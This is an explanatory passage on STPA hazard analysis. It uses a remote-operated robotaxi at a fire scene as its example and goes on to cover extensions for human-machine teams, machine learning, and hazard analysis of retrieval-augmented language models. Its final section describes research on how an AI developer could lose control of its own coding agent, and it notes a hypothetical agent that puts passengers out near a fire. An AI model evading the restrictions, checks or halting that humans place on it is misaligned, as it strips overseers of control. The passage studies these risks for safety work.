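A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The analyst therefore has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise her to include whatever the designers have some control over. The taxi company can change its cars, its software, its control centre and its procedures, so these are inside the boundary. The fire, the hose and the fire officer are outside it. There are two hazards:

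- H-1: The taxi enters the firefighters' working area (can lead to L-1 and L-2)
- H-2: The taxi blocks a fire engine (can lead to L-1 and L-2)

The working area is any ground the firefighters are using, including the ground under their hoses, so it changes shape as they work. H-2 can lead to injury as well as delay because a blocked engine may reach a trapped person too late.

Neither hazard includes a cause. Listing "the operator is distracted" or "the brakes fail" at this stage would be a mistake, because an analyst who starts with particular causes can easily overlook others. "The taxi drives unsafely" would also be a mistake, because the list is meant to define what "unsafe" means.

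The analyst restates each hazard as a safety constraint: the taxi must stay out of the working area, and it must not block a fire engine. She can add a constraint for when prevention has failed, such as "if the taxi enters the working area, the company must detect this and limit the harm". She does not yet say how to meet these constraints. They can be hard to satisfy together, because the obvious way to keep the taxi out of the working area is to stop it, and a stationary taxi may block the next fire engine.

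### The control structure

The second step is a diagram of who controls what. Commands point down the page and feedback points up. In table form, the taxi company's structure looks like this:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet dispatcher | The taxis' journeys | Assign a journey; keep taxis away from a street | Taxi positions; reports from operators |
| Remote operator | The vehicle software | Authorise the proposed path; draw a different path; order the taxi to stay | Camera images; the proposed path; requests for help |
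| Vehicle software | Steering, motor and brakes | Steer; accelerate; brake | Camera images; speed; position |

The software's request for help makes the operator act, but it counts as feedback because the software has no authority over her. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot has not taken charge of the airspace. A command in the table means only that the designers have provided, or will provide, a way to send it, and the recipient may not obey.

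The analyst does not draw the fire officer as a controller, because his wave reaches the company only as part of a camera image. She can then see from the diagram that the person with the best view of the danger has no way to command the taxi.

The analyst can also work out what feedback each controller needs. The operator is responsible for authorising only paths that keep clear of the firefighters. To do that, the operator needs a correct belief about where the firefighters and their equipment are now, which requires both the images and the time the camera took each one. The table lists images but no times, so the analyst has found missing feedback before considering any errors.

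HTA identified the task "check that the images are current" but didn't specify who would do it or how. The control structure makes the analyst ask whether the operator has any means of checking. However, it leaves out most of what the operator does between seeing an image and giving a command, so a task analysis is still useful for that part.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. She considers four types: the controller does not give the command, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets it last too long or stop too soon. Every entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. This is the result for "authorise the proposed path":

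| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The operator does not authorise the proposed path when the path is clear and the taxi is blocking a fire engine | H-2 |
| Given | UCA-2: The operator authorises the proposed path when it crosses the firefighters' working area | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-3: The operator authorises the proposed path when it ends where the taxi will block a fire engine | H-2 |
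| Too early | UCA-4: The operator authorises the proposed path before a fire engine that needs the same lane has passed | H-2 |
| Too late | UCA-5: The operator authorises the proposed path after firefighters have moved into it, although it was clear when the software proposed it | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-6: The operator cancels the authorisation when the taxi is halfway across a lane that a fire engine needs | H-2 |
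| Applied too long | UCA-7: The operator leaves the authorisation in force after firefighters have moved into the path ahead of the moving taxi | H-1 |

The last two entries apply if the software treats an authorisation as valid until the taxi reaches the end of the path or the operator orders it to stay. The street can then change while the authorisation is still valid. An analyst might miss this because the operator presses a button only once, so her command seems to have no duration, and mark that type "not applicable". Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check every "not applicable" for this reason.

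The context in each entry describes the actual state of the street. An entry such as "The operator authorises the path when she wrongly believes it is clear" would mix up the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the analyst identifies causes in the next step. The analyst also ignores existing safeguards. The software brakes for obstacles it recognises, which will often prevent an accident after UCA-2, but the analyst still lists UCA-2 because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work.

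Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller. UCA-2 means that the operator must not authorise a path that crosses the working area, and UCA-7 means that she must withdraw an authorisation when firefighters move into the path. The second constraint looks unreasonable for someone supervising several taxis at once, so the designers might give that task to the software.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. The claim is plausible because it concerns the form of a command, which a controller either gives or does not, at some moment and perhaps for some duration. It does not cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe. An analyst who has never watched a fire crew at work may not know that crews keep moving hoses long after they arrive, and she cannot learn this from a list of types. The overlap between UCA-2 and UCA-5 is harmless, since either entry would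 lead her to the hose accident.

### Loss scenarios and a requirement

In the fourth step, analysts identify two kinds of loss scenario to explain why hazards could occur. In the first, something leads a controller to give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. In the second, the controller gives a safe command, but the controlled process does not carry it out properly.

The accident with the hose is of the first kind, and the analyst works backwards from UCA-2. The operator authorises the path because she believes that the lane is clear, and she believes this because her images are old. Leveson and Thomas insist that the analyst go on to explain why the feedback was wrong, since nobody can fix late images without knowing what makes them late. Suppose that the control centre's video program holds images back for four seconds so that they play smoothly over an uneven mobile connection.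 The full scenario then reads:

> Firefighters pull a hose across the open lane. The video program delays the feed by four seconds to keep it smooth, so the operator still sees a clear lane and authorises a path along it (UCA-2). The vehicle software has no category for a flat hose and follows the path. The taxi stops on the hose (H-1), and the crew inside the building loses water (L-2).

Every component in this scenario works as designed. The designers of the video program had a target for smoothness, and nobody had set a limit on how old an image could be. The analyst can now write the missing requirement:

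The vehicle software must reject an authorisation unless it reaches the taxi within two seconds after the camera took the latest image on the operator's screen.

To meet this requirement, the camera stamps each image with the time, the operator's console attaches the latest stamp to her command, and the software compares the stamp with its own clock. A tester can check the result by adding delays to the connection. The requirement covers delays in both directions, whereas the remedy from the SHERPA analysis, which disables the operator's button when her images are old, covers only delays from the car to the control centre.

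The analyst then has to recheck the table, because the new requirement affects other entries. If the connection is so slow that no image arrives in time, the software will reject every authorisation and the taxi will stay put, perhaps in front of a fire engine, which is H-2 with a new cause. The company needs another way to move the car, such as an external control panel for firefighters. The requirement also doesn't prevent UCA-7, where the hose appears after the taxi has set off. To prevent that, the software would have to recognise hoses or keep a fixed distance from any fire engine at work.

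In a scenario of the second kind, the operator makes a good decision and commits none of the seven unsafe control actions, but a hazard still occurs. For example, the taxi is blocking a fire engine that has come up behind it. The operator authorises a clear path at the right moment, but the connection drops and the command never arrives. Her console displays "authorised" as soon as she presses the button, so she turns to another taxi, and the first one stays where it is (H-2).

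A dropped connection is an ordinary failure that an older method would also list. Here it causes harm because it combines with a console that confirms the wrong thing. Leveson and Thomas identify a controller's assumption that an earlier command has worked as a common flaw. They also warn against listing single causes such as "connection lost", because such a list hides how causes combine.

It is hard to know when to stop writing scenarios. The handbook offers long lists of possible causes for each part of the control loop, but beginners may still not know where to start, and a reviewer may struggle to tell whether anything is missing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal method that gives scenarios a fixed structure, like that of an unsafe control action, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

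### The control structure of Australian roads

The taxi company's structure stops at the dispatcher, but the company answers to regulators, who answer to governments. In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2024) modelled these higher levels for Australia to find out whether the country's existing controls could cope with technologies new to its roads. They used the STAMP control structure but did not carry out the later steps of STPA.

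The researchers drafted the model in three two-hour workshops, starting from Salmon and Read's earlier model for the state of Queensland. That work, *Who is in control of road safety?*, had found fewer formal controls on the roads than in other safety-critical fields, and many relationships in which one party influences another without controlling it. Ten specialists from government, universities, technology companies and consultancies then reviewed the new draft in a two-hour online workshop. To prompt discussion, they considered AI cameras that catch drivers holding phones, and highly automated vehicles. The researchers then sent them a revised model, and two of the ten replied with further comments.

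The finished structure has thirteen international actors at the top, such as standards bodies and foreign car makers. Below them it divides into two sides, one for designing and building technology and one for operating it. Each side has five levels. Read and colleagues counted the actors at the upper four:

| Level | Design and construction | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parliament and legislatures | 10 | 11 |
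| 2. Government agencies, industry associations, user groups, courts, universities | 28 | 33 |
| 3. Operational delivery and management | 19 | 25 |
| 4. Project management (design side); local management and supervision (operations side) | 11 | 17 |

The fifth level, where the work is carried out, consists of design, construction and testing on the design side, and vehicles, road users and their surroundings on the operations side. The analysis found dozens of bodies at level 2 that have to coordinate before a new technology can go safely into use. The researchers note that having many controls does not show that they work.

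They looked for gaps by going back over the specialists' remarks, drawing on their own knowledge of road safety, and comparing the model with published control structures for civil aviation, rail, construction and a military missile simulation. If another field had a control that the roads lacked, they discussed whether it would help with new technology.

Several controls were missing. Australia had no independent road safety regulator on the design side. Its national transport safety investigator could examine aviation, rail and shipping accidents, but not road accidents. Driver licensing took no account of people who use automated vehicles. And no process required a manufacturer to tell governments, retailers or buyers about risks that it had found but could not design out, such as cameras that recognise objects less reliably in certain weather. The taxi's inability to detect flat hoses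 is a risk of this type, and its makers might know about it without any fire service knowing.

Feedback was also missing. Nobody systematically tracked how owners modify or work around new technology, or how road users change their behaviour in response to it. Cyclists who learn that automated cars always give way might start pulling out in front of them, and then do the same to cars with human drivers. The researchers knew of no road transport system that could monitor such changes continuously.

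The absence of a regulator is documented, but the claim that it adds to the risk from automated vehicles rests largely on a comparison with aviation and rail. The researchers did not test that claim against accident data, and three of them decided which absences counted as gaps. The model is most useful as a list of questions for a government, and it includes controls that an analysis of the car alone would leave out. Some of its details will become outdated, because Australia was already planning a regulator for automated vehicles in service.

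### Where the boundary lies

An analysis of the same taxi can give different results if the analyst draws the system boundary elsewhere. If the fire service is outside the system, the officer's wave is a pattern in an image, but if it is inside, "move back" is one of his commands and the analyst takes it through the four types. She would then write "the officer orders the taxi back, but nobody at the company receives the order", and might recommend a radio channel between fire crews and taxi companies. That could prevent more accidents than any limit on the age of images. The advice to include what the designers can control makes sense for a company that has to build something, but it tends to exclude remedies that need someone else's agreement.

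The list of hazards matters just as much. An AI agent that cut waiting times by asking passengers to get out and walk could leave one beside the fire. Injury is on the list of losses, but neither hazard covers this case, because the empty taxi is outside the working area and not in anyone's way. The analyst could add a third hazard, "the passenger is outside the taxi and close to the fire", and the method would then lead her to ask which commands could cause it. Unlike with a list of task errors, she does not have to predict the agent's reasoning, though she still has to think of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe command that fits no hazard on the list is a sign that one may be missing.

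Lintern and Kugler raised a deeper objection in 2017, arguing that the hierarchy itself can encourage safety by micromanagement and a reliance on feedback after problems have appeared. Read and colleagues acknowledge this argument. An example of the first danger is a taxi that may move only with permission from a distant control centre, even when a fire officer is standing beside it. However, STPA does not prescribe such an arrangement, and an analyst could use it to show the arrangement's drawbacks.

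Read and colleagues add that STPA does not explicitly identify risks that arise when failures interact. STPA's developers, however, recommend it for finding unsafe interactions. Both descriptions are fair because a loss scenario can combine several causes of one unsafe command, as the late images and the unrecognised hose do, but the basic method has no step for combining one controller's unsafe command with another's. Researchers have since extended the method to controllers that act together.

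### Long lists without probabilities

The taxi is a small system, with three controllers and eight commands. One command produced seven unsafe control actions. If the others produced as many, there would be 56, and with five loss scenarios for each, there would be 280 scenarios to write and read. Read and colleagues say one disadvantage of the method is that its outputs become complex and unwieldy. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad commands and no more than seven to ten hazards, then adding detail where it matters. This helps at the beginning, but a system with many commands will still produce a long list by the end.

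Ranking a long list by risk would make it easier to manage, but STPA gives no probabilities. The table does not show whether UCA-2 will happen once a week or once in a century. The company can rank entries by the severity of the losses they lead to, since each entry links to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. This does not help with the taxi, because both hazards can lead to both losses.

Defenders of the method leave probabilities out on purpose. Reliability calculations treat failures as random events with stable rates, which suits valves and bearings, but Leveson argues that software and people do not meet this assumption. The program that delays the images does so every time because somebody designed it that way, so it has no failure rate.

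New systems also lack relevant records. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". She points out that companies usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough, so figures from the old ones may not apply. Past figures may not apply to an unchanged system either, if its surroundings have changed.

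The remaining reasons concern how people estimate and use probabilities. Psychologists have found that people are bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events. Leveson and Thomas report that real projects have often dismissed hazards early on as marginal or extremely unlikely, only for analysts using STPA to find reasonable ways they could occur. They also cite a maker of lithium-ion aircraft batteries that calculated a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

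Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by probability. On this view, the taxi company should worry most about constraints that depend on a weak control, such as telling operators to be careful, and less about those that the software enforces. An analyst can make this comparison before the system exists.

These arguments are strong against a precise figure for a new design but weaker against estimates of any kind. The video program may behave identically every time, but after a few months on the road the company could count how often fire crews lay hose across an open lane while a taxi is waiting. A company that can afford only ten of fifty possible remedies has to choose among them, and unless it ranks them by severity and strength of control alone, someone will guess at likelihoods without writing them down. Analysts can reasonably leave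 probabilities out while they search for hazards, so that they don't discard any too early, and use whatever evidence there is when the company decides what to fix first.

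## STPA for people and AI systems that share control

Suppose the remote operator has authorised a path through the open lane, past the fire engine. The taxi waits because a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. Meanwhile, the operator decides it would be better to turn the taxi round in the space behind the fire engine, so she draws a new path and sends it. At that moment the pedestrian reaches the pavement, and the vehicle software starts along the old path. The taxi has moved two metres by the time the new path arrives, so the turn that would have fitted behind the fire engine now takes the front wheels over a hose.

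The taxi could have set off safely if the operator had not changed its path, and the operator could have changed the path safely if the taxi had stayed where it was. The two-second limit on the age of the operator's images does not prevent the accident, because a taxi can move two metres in that time. An analyst using basic STPA examines one command at a time, so she would find this accident only if she thought to include the other controller's action in the context, which the four types of unsafe control action do not prompt her to do.

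Basic STPA can still find some problems between team members. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of a drone fleet in which software proposes courses of action and an operator approves them. In one loss scenario, the software revises its proposals so often that the operator keeps reviewing them and approves too late. Kopeikin and colleagues call STPA powerful but say analysts need more guidance to find such interactions systematically.

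Sharing control is difficult partly because team members act on predictions about each other. Leveson and Thomas distinguish feedback control, in which a driver sees the car slow down and presses the accelerator, from feedforward control, in which the driver sees a hill coming and presses it before the car slows. The operator used feedforward control when she drew a path from the spot where she expected the taxi to be. She predicted the street correctly but not what the software would do next.

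Two extensions of STPA developed at MIT help with analyzing shared control. One covers a person's beliefs in more detail, and the other covers combinations of commands.

### Why the operator sent the path

In STPA, analysts consider how a system's design could lead people into error, but France's 2017 master's thesis, *Engineering for humans*, argues that the method gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do. The thesis extends STPA with a more detailed model of the human controller, which Thomas developed from his earlier work and France evaluated.

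*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) shows how the model divides up a person's thinking. The person holds beliefs about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment, updates them with new information, and uses them to choose a command. The analyst starts from an unsafe control action and lists the beliefs that bear on it, then asks how each belief could be wrong, how the person came to hold it, and how the person chose a command based on it.

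Take the unsafe control action "the operator sends a new path after the taxi has set off on the old one". The operator could hold any of these false beliefs:

- **State:** the taxi is standing still, or the software is in a mode in which it waits for her instructions.
- **Behaviour:** the software always holds the taxi still while an operator is drawing.
- **Environment:** there is enough clear ground behind the fire engine for a wider turn.

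The analyst next looks at how these beliefs formed. The drawing tool may cover the panel where the console shows that the taxi is setting off. The operator may have learned to expect the taxi to stay put while she draws, because on dozens of earlier calls it happened to have no authorised path to follow.

She could also have ordered the taxi to stay before she started drawing, but the procedure doesn't include this step, which takes time when other taxis are waiting. These causes need different remedies. Moving the panel would correct a false belief about the taxi's state, but an operator who is sure the software will wait for her may not look at the panel.

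A basic analysis might stop at "the operator believes that the taxi is stationary". The extension requires the analyst to go further, but she still needs evidence about attention and memory, or a colleague who knows it, to judge what a busy operator is likely to notice. France presents the model partly as a framework for discussion between human factors experts and other engineers.

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applies the extension to stall recovery, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. A stalled aircraft has lost lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. On that aircraft, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. Lowering the nose could bring the speed back into the valid range and restart the warning.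 A pilot could then reasonably form a false belief about the aircraft's behaviour, namely that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

In the larger trial, Thomas and France worked with General Motors to compare four automated parking designs with different levels of automation. According to MIT's summary of their report, more automation reduced the impact of some unsafe actions by the driver but introduced new ones, along with possible unsafe actions by the automation. In total, the highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent.

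That figure does not mean that those designs were 50% more dangerous, because each new command an automated controller brings adds entries to the list, and some entries describe events that will hardly ever happen. The result is still a useful warning to manufacturers who expect automation simply to remove the driver's mistakes. According to the summary, the extension also found more complex scenarios than analysts typically find, but that judgement comes from the people who developed the method.

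### Nine ways of sharing control

The human-controller extension still examines one person at a time, but Kopeikin and colleagues start from the team. They describe nine "collaborative control dynamics", which are ways controllers work together or change how they do so, and define each using STAMP's control structures, process models and safety constraints. The table gives an example of each dynamic from the taxi company.

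| Dynamic | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate without one commanding the other | Two operators agree which of them will deal with the street |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers each supply part of the control that a process needs | The operator chooses the path and the software steers along it |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their models of the situation consistent | The operator and the software agree on whether the taxi is moving |
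| Shared authority | More than one controller can give the same command | Two operators can both send paths to the same taxi |
| Transfer of authority | One controller passes authority to another | An operator hands the taxi to a colleague at the end of her shift |
| Dynamic authority | A controller's powers change | The software picks its own path on an open road but needs approval near a fire engine |
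| Dynamic hierarchy | The order of command changes | A fire officer with a control panel takes charge of the taxi |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or processes join or leave | A second taxi turns into the street |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | The mobile connection drops |

To see whether real designs have these features, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, such as those between the collision-avoidance systems of two aircraft. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying. The researchers warn that the sample does not represent all systems, but it shows that designers are planning teams of this kind, so a method for analysing them would be useful.

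The extension also changes the control structure. Besides each controller's process model, the analyst records its model of its collaborators and whether the controllers send each other messages, only observe each other, or have to guess. For the taxi, the analyst can see a gap before considering any commands. The operator has some idea of what the software will do, but the software has no information about whether the operator is drawing a path.

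### Unsafe combinations

In place of a single unsafe control action, the analyst looks for an unsafe combination of control actions. She starts with whether each controller gives each command. If the operator may or may not send a new path, and the software may or may not set off, there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations:

| Operator sends a new path | Software sets off | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The taxi is blocking a fire engine and the old path is clear (H-2) |
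| No | Yes | Firefighters have moved onto the old path since the operator authorised it (H-1) |
| Yes | No | The taxi is blocking a fire engine and the new path is clear (H-2) |
| Yes | Yes | The new path is clear only from the spot where the taxi was standing (H-1) |

The table now includes the hose accident and the opposite problem, in which nobody moves the taxi, perhaps because the operator and the software are each waiting for the other. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, describes the search as covering gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The stationary taxi is a gap because nobody gives a necessary command, and the hose accident is an overlap because two controllers direct the same movement.

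Kopeikin and colleagues treat timing in a second table. The analyst compares the start and end of one controller's command with the start and end of the other's. With one command each, there are four pairs of events, and either event in a pair may come first, which gives eight orderings. Suppose the operator's command starts when she begins to draw the path and ends when the taxi receives it. The dangerous ordering is then the one in which the software sets off before the operator's command ends. If her command ends first, the taxi receives the path while it is still standing and turns round safely.

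Each additional command doubles the number of combinations, because it may be given or not, so *n* commands have 2ⁿ combinations. Two controllers with two commands each have 2⁴ = 16. The taxi company's eight commands have 2⁸ = 256, compared with 16 entries if the analyst considers each command separately. Twenty commands would have more than a million. These totals don't include timing.

Kopeikin limits the work with an algorithm that automates part of the search and uses abstraction, which means treating several detailed things as one. An analyst could, for example, sort the taxi company's eight commands into three groups: sending taxis to streets, deciding what a stopped taxi should do, and moving it. Three groups have only 2³ = 8 combinations, and she would divide a group again only where a combination looked unsafe. However, a group can hide a dangerous detail. "Moving the taxi" includes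 both accelerating and steering, and an analyst who judged the whole group safe would never ask what happens if the software accelerates without steering.

The list also depends on who counts as a member of the team. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) discusses mismatches between authority and responsibility in teams that fly electric aircraft. The fire officer's lack of any command over the taxi is such a mismatch. The analyst can see it in the control structure but not in the table of combinations, because the officer has no commands to list there.

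### From a combination to its causes

The analyst next explains how each unsafe combination could happen. Kopeikin and colleagues give four steps for doing this, illustrated below with the hose accident.

1. She works out how the team could have produced the combination. The operator changed her plan while the software was still carrying out the old one.
2. She looks for causes inside each controller. The operator believed that the taxi was stationary. The software treated its old authorisation as valid until a new path arrived.
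3. She goes through the collaborative dynamics. The software gave no notice before setting off, so lateral coordination was missing. Cognitive alignment had broken down, because the two controllers disagreed about whether the taxi was about to move.
4. She considers the remaining causes much as in basic STPA, including delays in the connection and faults in the sensors.

The third step adds the most. The second step could lead the company to tell operators to check that a taxi is stationary before they send a path, but the software could still move the taxi a moment after the check. The third step considers the team and leads to a requirement that concerns both controllers. When an operator opens the drawing tool, the software must hold the taxi still until it receives a path that starts from the taxi's current position.

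The analyst has to check this requirement against the table again. An operator who opens the drawing tool and then turns to another taxi would leave the first one stopped, possibly in front of a fire engine. The hold therefore needs a time limit and an alarm at the operator's desk. When the limit runs out, the software should prompt the operator for a new decision, because firefighters may be on the old path by then.

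### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Kopeikin applied the full method, STPA-Teaming, to a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that were absent from an earlier hazard analysis of the same system. Kopeikin also traced the results to decisions about the system's architecture, so that designers could see which choice led to which hazard.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the extension finds more than basic STPA. Kopeikin developed the method and carried out the case study, and Leveson supervised the thesis. Anyone who analyses a system a second time is likely to find something new, whatever the method, and an expert in collaborative control is likely to notice problems of collaboration. In a fairer test, two equally trained teams would analyse the same design, one with basic STPA and the other with the extension. Specialists who did not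 know which team wrote which list would then judge how many of the findings were real and how much they mattered.

A drone programme at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment provides some evidence that these problems occur in practice. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* reports observations of multi-drone missions in which communication degraded, roles became unclear, and the intentions of operators and autonomous agents diverged. The paper uses STPA-Coordination, a different extension of STPA, to model the control structure and identify unsafe control actions. The observed problems resemble several of the nine dynamics, but the observations don't show that an analyst using either extension would have predicted them before the drones flew.

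### Trust, learning and changing roles

Of these three, STPA-Teaming deals best with changing roles. When one operator hands the taxi to another at the end of a shift, each may believe the other is responsible for it, or both may send it paths. The entry for transfer of authority prompts the analyst to look for such handovers, though she can examine only those she knows about. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish controllers that engineers designed together from those that "meet in field", and the taxi and the fire officer are the second kind. The analyst can list the roles a fire officer might take, but the officer and the taxi may work out a different arrangement in the street.

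Trust is not among the nine dynamics, and the two extensions cover it only once it has affected a belief or a command. Suppose the software has proposed a safe path on 500 calls in a row. The operator now approves its proposals at a glance, and on the next call she approves a path that crosses a hose. The analyst can record the unsafe command and use the human-controller extension to record its cause, an overconfident belief about the software's behaviour. Neither extension describes how that confidence built up or helps the analyst estimate when an operator will stop checking properly.

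Learning is also missing from the nine. The human-controller extension includes updates to a person's beliefs, so it can represent an operator who learns that the taxi waits while she draws. That belief becomes false if a software update removes the wait. An analyst can cover this by adding the company's engineers to the control structure, with "install an update" as one of their commands. The command is unsafe when the update changes how the taxi responds and the operators do not yet know about the change.

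This works for changes that arrive in separate versions. Software that adjusts itself during operation is harder to analyze, because there may be no moment when anyone commands a change. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) adapts STPA to such systems, so the underlying theory does not exclude them. But an analyst studying a person and a program that adapt to each other would have to combine that work with STPA-Teaming herself.

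She would also need data on how such pairs change over weeks or months. She could look to studies of human teams, but Neogi and colleagues caution that findings from those studies do not transfer one-to-one to teams that include machines. For example, a human colleague who saw the operator start to draw would probably wait for her to finish, but the taxi's software will wait only if someone has written that requirement.

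## STPA applied to machine learning and to AI developers

In a machine-learning system, engineers write few of the rules. Suppose the taxi company replaces its route planner with a model trained on recordings of past calls. The new planner usually keeps the taxi still while an operator draws a path, because taxis in the recordings stood still, but no line of code requires it. An analyst cannot look up a stored value to find out whether the planner's process model represents the lane as clear or blocked. Whatever the planner has learned about lanes and hoses is spread across millions of numbers that nobody can read as statements about a street. The next round of training will change those numbers, and the planner may then no longer keep the taxi still.

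This causes the most trouble in STPA's last step, writing loss scenarios. Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions concern the street and the commands, so sending the taxi across the firefighters' working area is unsafe whatever kind of program gives the command. In a loss scenario, however, the analyst has to explain why the planner gave that command, usually by finding an error in its process model. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. It notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but analysts have to reinterpret them for trained controllers.

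The analyst can still look for causes outside the model, such as a set of recordings with hardly any flat hoses in it, though this identifies only possible causes. She can also put the safeguard outside the model. For example, the rule that rejects an authorisation based on old images can stay in a small conventional program that checks every path before the taxi moves. This works only for dangers that somebody can express as a rule.

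### Learned models in three case studies

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) asked whether opaque and changeable models need a different kind of hazard analysis. They applied STPA to three systems, each with a different type of model and a different role for people.

| System | Type of model | Role of people | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, under development in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician makes the final decisions | Death or injury; the physician's credibility; patient privacy |
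| Automatic insulin dosing for people with diabetes, under development in Canada | Reinforcement learning | Nobody approves individual doses | Death or injury; comfort and autonomy; money |
| Generating images for video storyboards | Text-to-image model | An artist writes the prompts | Creativity; diversity; reputation |

Rismani did the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis system, she relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the developers. For the insulin system, she met two reinforcement-learning researchers every month. For the storyboards, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen. She drew three system boundaries for each of the three cases, covering development as well as use, and produced nine control diagrams.

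Analysts could apply STPA's four steps to machine learning, but they had to change what they put into them. The losses they considered included social harms as well as injuries and poor performance. People disagree about which social harms count, so the researchers recommend working from published lists of these harms, from regulations and from consultation with the people affected.

Developers choose a model's training data and design, but they don't control what it learns and may not understand it. The system boundary in the diagrams therefore includes the teams that collect the data, build the model and use it, as well as the model itself.

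A hospital's rules can determine whether the physician or the software sits higher in the control diagram. If a physician may ignore the sepsis warning, the warning is feedback and she belongs above the software. If the hospital requires her to act on it, the warning constrains her decisions and the software belongs above her. The same software can therefore have different unsafe control actions in two hospitals.

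Rismani and colleagues sort unsafe control actions into malfunctions, bad design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams. This is looser than the definition in the *STPA Handbook*. One of their examples, a development team receiving the wrong safety requirements, is not a command and would count as a cause under the handbook's definition. The looser scheme may still suit beginners. Missing feedback between teams was a recurring cause across the cases, for example when one group trains a model on data that another group collected earlier for its own purposes.

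The researchers used the case studies to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried a draft, and the researchers clarified the wording in response to their comments. Rismani and colleagues say PHASE helps analysts find hazards that arise between components, include harms with social causes, trace each harm to someone able to prevent it, and keep the analysis up to date as the system changes.

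The fourth benefit is the relevant one for retraining. In PHASE, the analyst records a change in what a model has learned as a change in its process model, and a change in its output as a change in its commands, but she still has to discover these changes. For an insulin system that keeps adapting, she might correctly record a changed process model every week without learning whether the next dose is safe. She would also need a trigger for repeating the analysis, such as doses that drift outside a set range.

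The study shows that STPA can describe learned systems, but the researchers did not test whether PHASE finds more hazards than another method. They also acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback captures collaboration poorly, and that none of their cases involved an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

Testing offers another way to deal with a model that nobody can read. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, did this for the US Department of Defense while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They studied language models that look up documents before answering. Experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from a blank page, so the project used STPA to build a reusable model with six critical scenarios:

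- a malicious user obtains malicious content;
- a user puts the system to an unauthorised use;
- the system produces unacceptable content in reply to a harmless request;
- poor output goes unnoticed;
- the user notices poor output but cannot correct it;
- the user relies on the system too much or too little.

Each scenario comes with at least one test, and most have several, so that testers who cannot inspect the model's internals can still test the whole system with users. The project also ranks the scenarios. In a fictional business-intelligence office, unnoticed poor output rated high for both technical risk and effect on the work, while unacceptable replies to harmless requests rated low for both. Ready-made scenarios save time, but an analyst who starts with six may not look for others.

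### A developer that uses its own coding agent

Some AI companies use their own models to write the code that the company runs on. A coding agent may work for hours inside the systems that its developer uses to build, test and monitor AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) asked how such a company could lose control of the agent's work, meaning that people could no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* had concentrated on the loss of confidential information.

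The company in the study is a composite that the researchers assembled from safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws in California and the European Union. They gave it a realistic set of safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code, restricted working environments for at least some agents, and channels for reporting problems. They then used three methods to look for what could still go wrong.

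The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist only as an outline. Cody Fleming described it in a 2015 MIT thesis. The analyst takes a document that explains how people intend to run a system and extracts the controllers, commands and feedback. She then records as findings any incomplete control loops, safety responsibilities that no one holds, and controllers that affect each other but don't coordinate.

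AI developers don't publish a document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. They marked each element of the control structure as stated, implied or absent. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and judged each requirement "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown". For an "unknown" requirement, the company would have to disclose more information before an outsider could check it.

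### Responsibilities without owners

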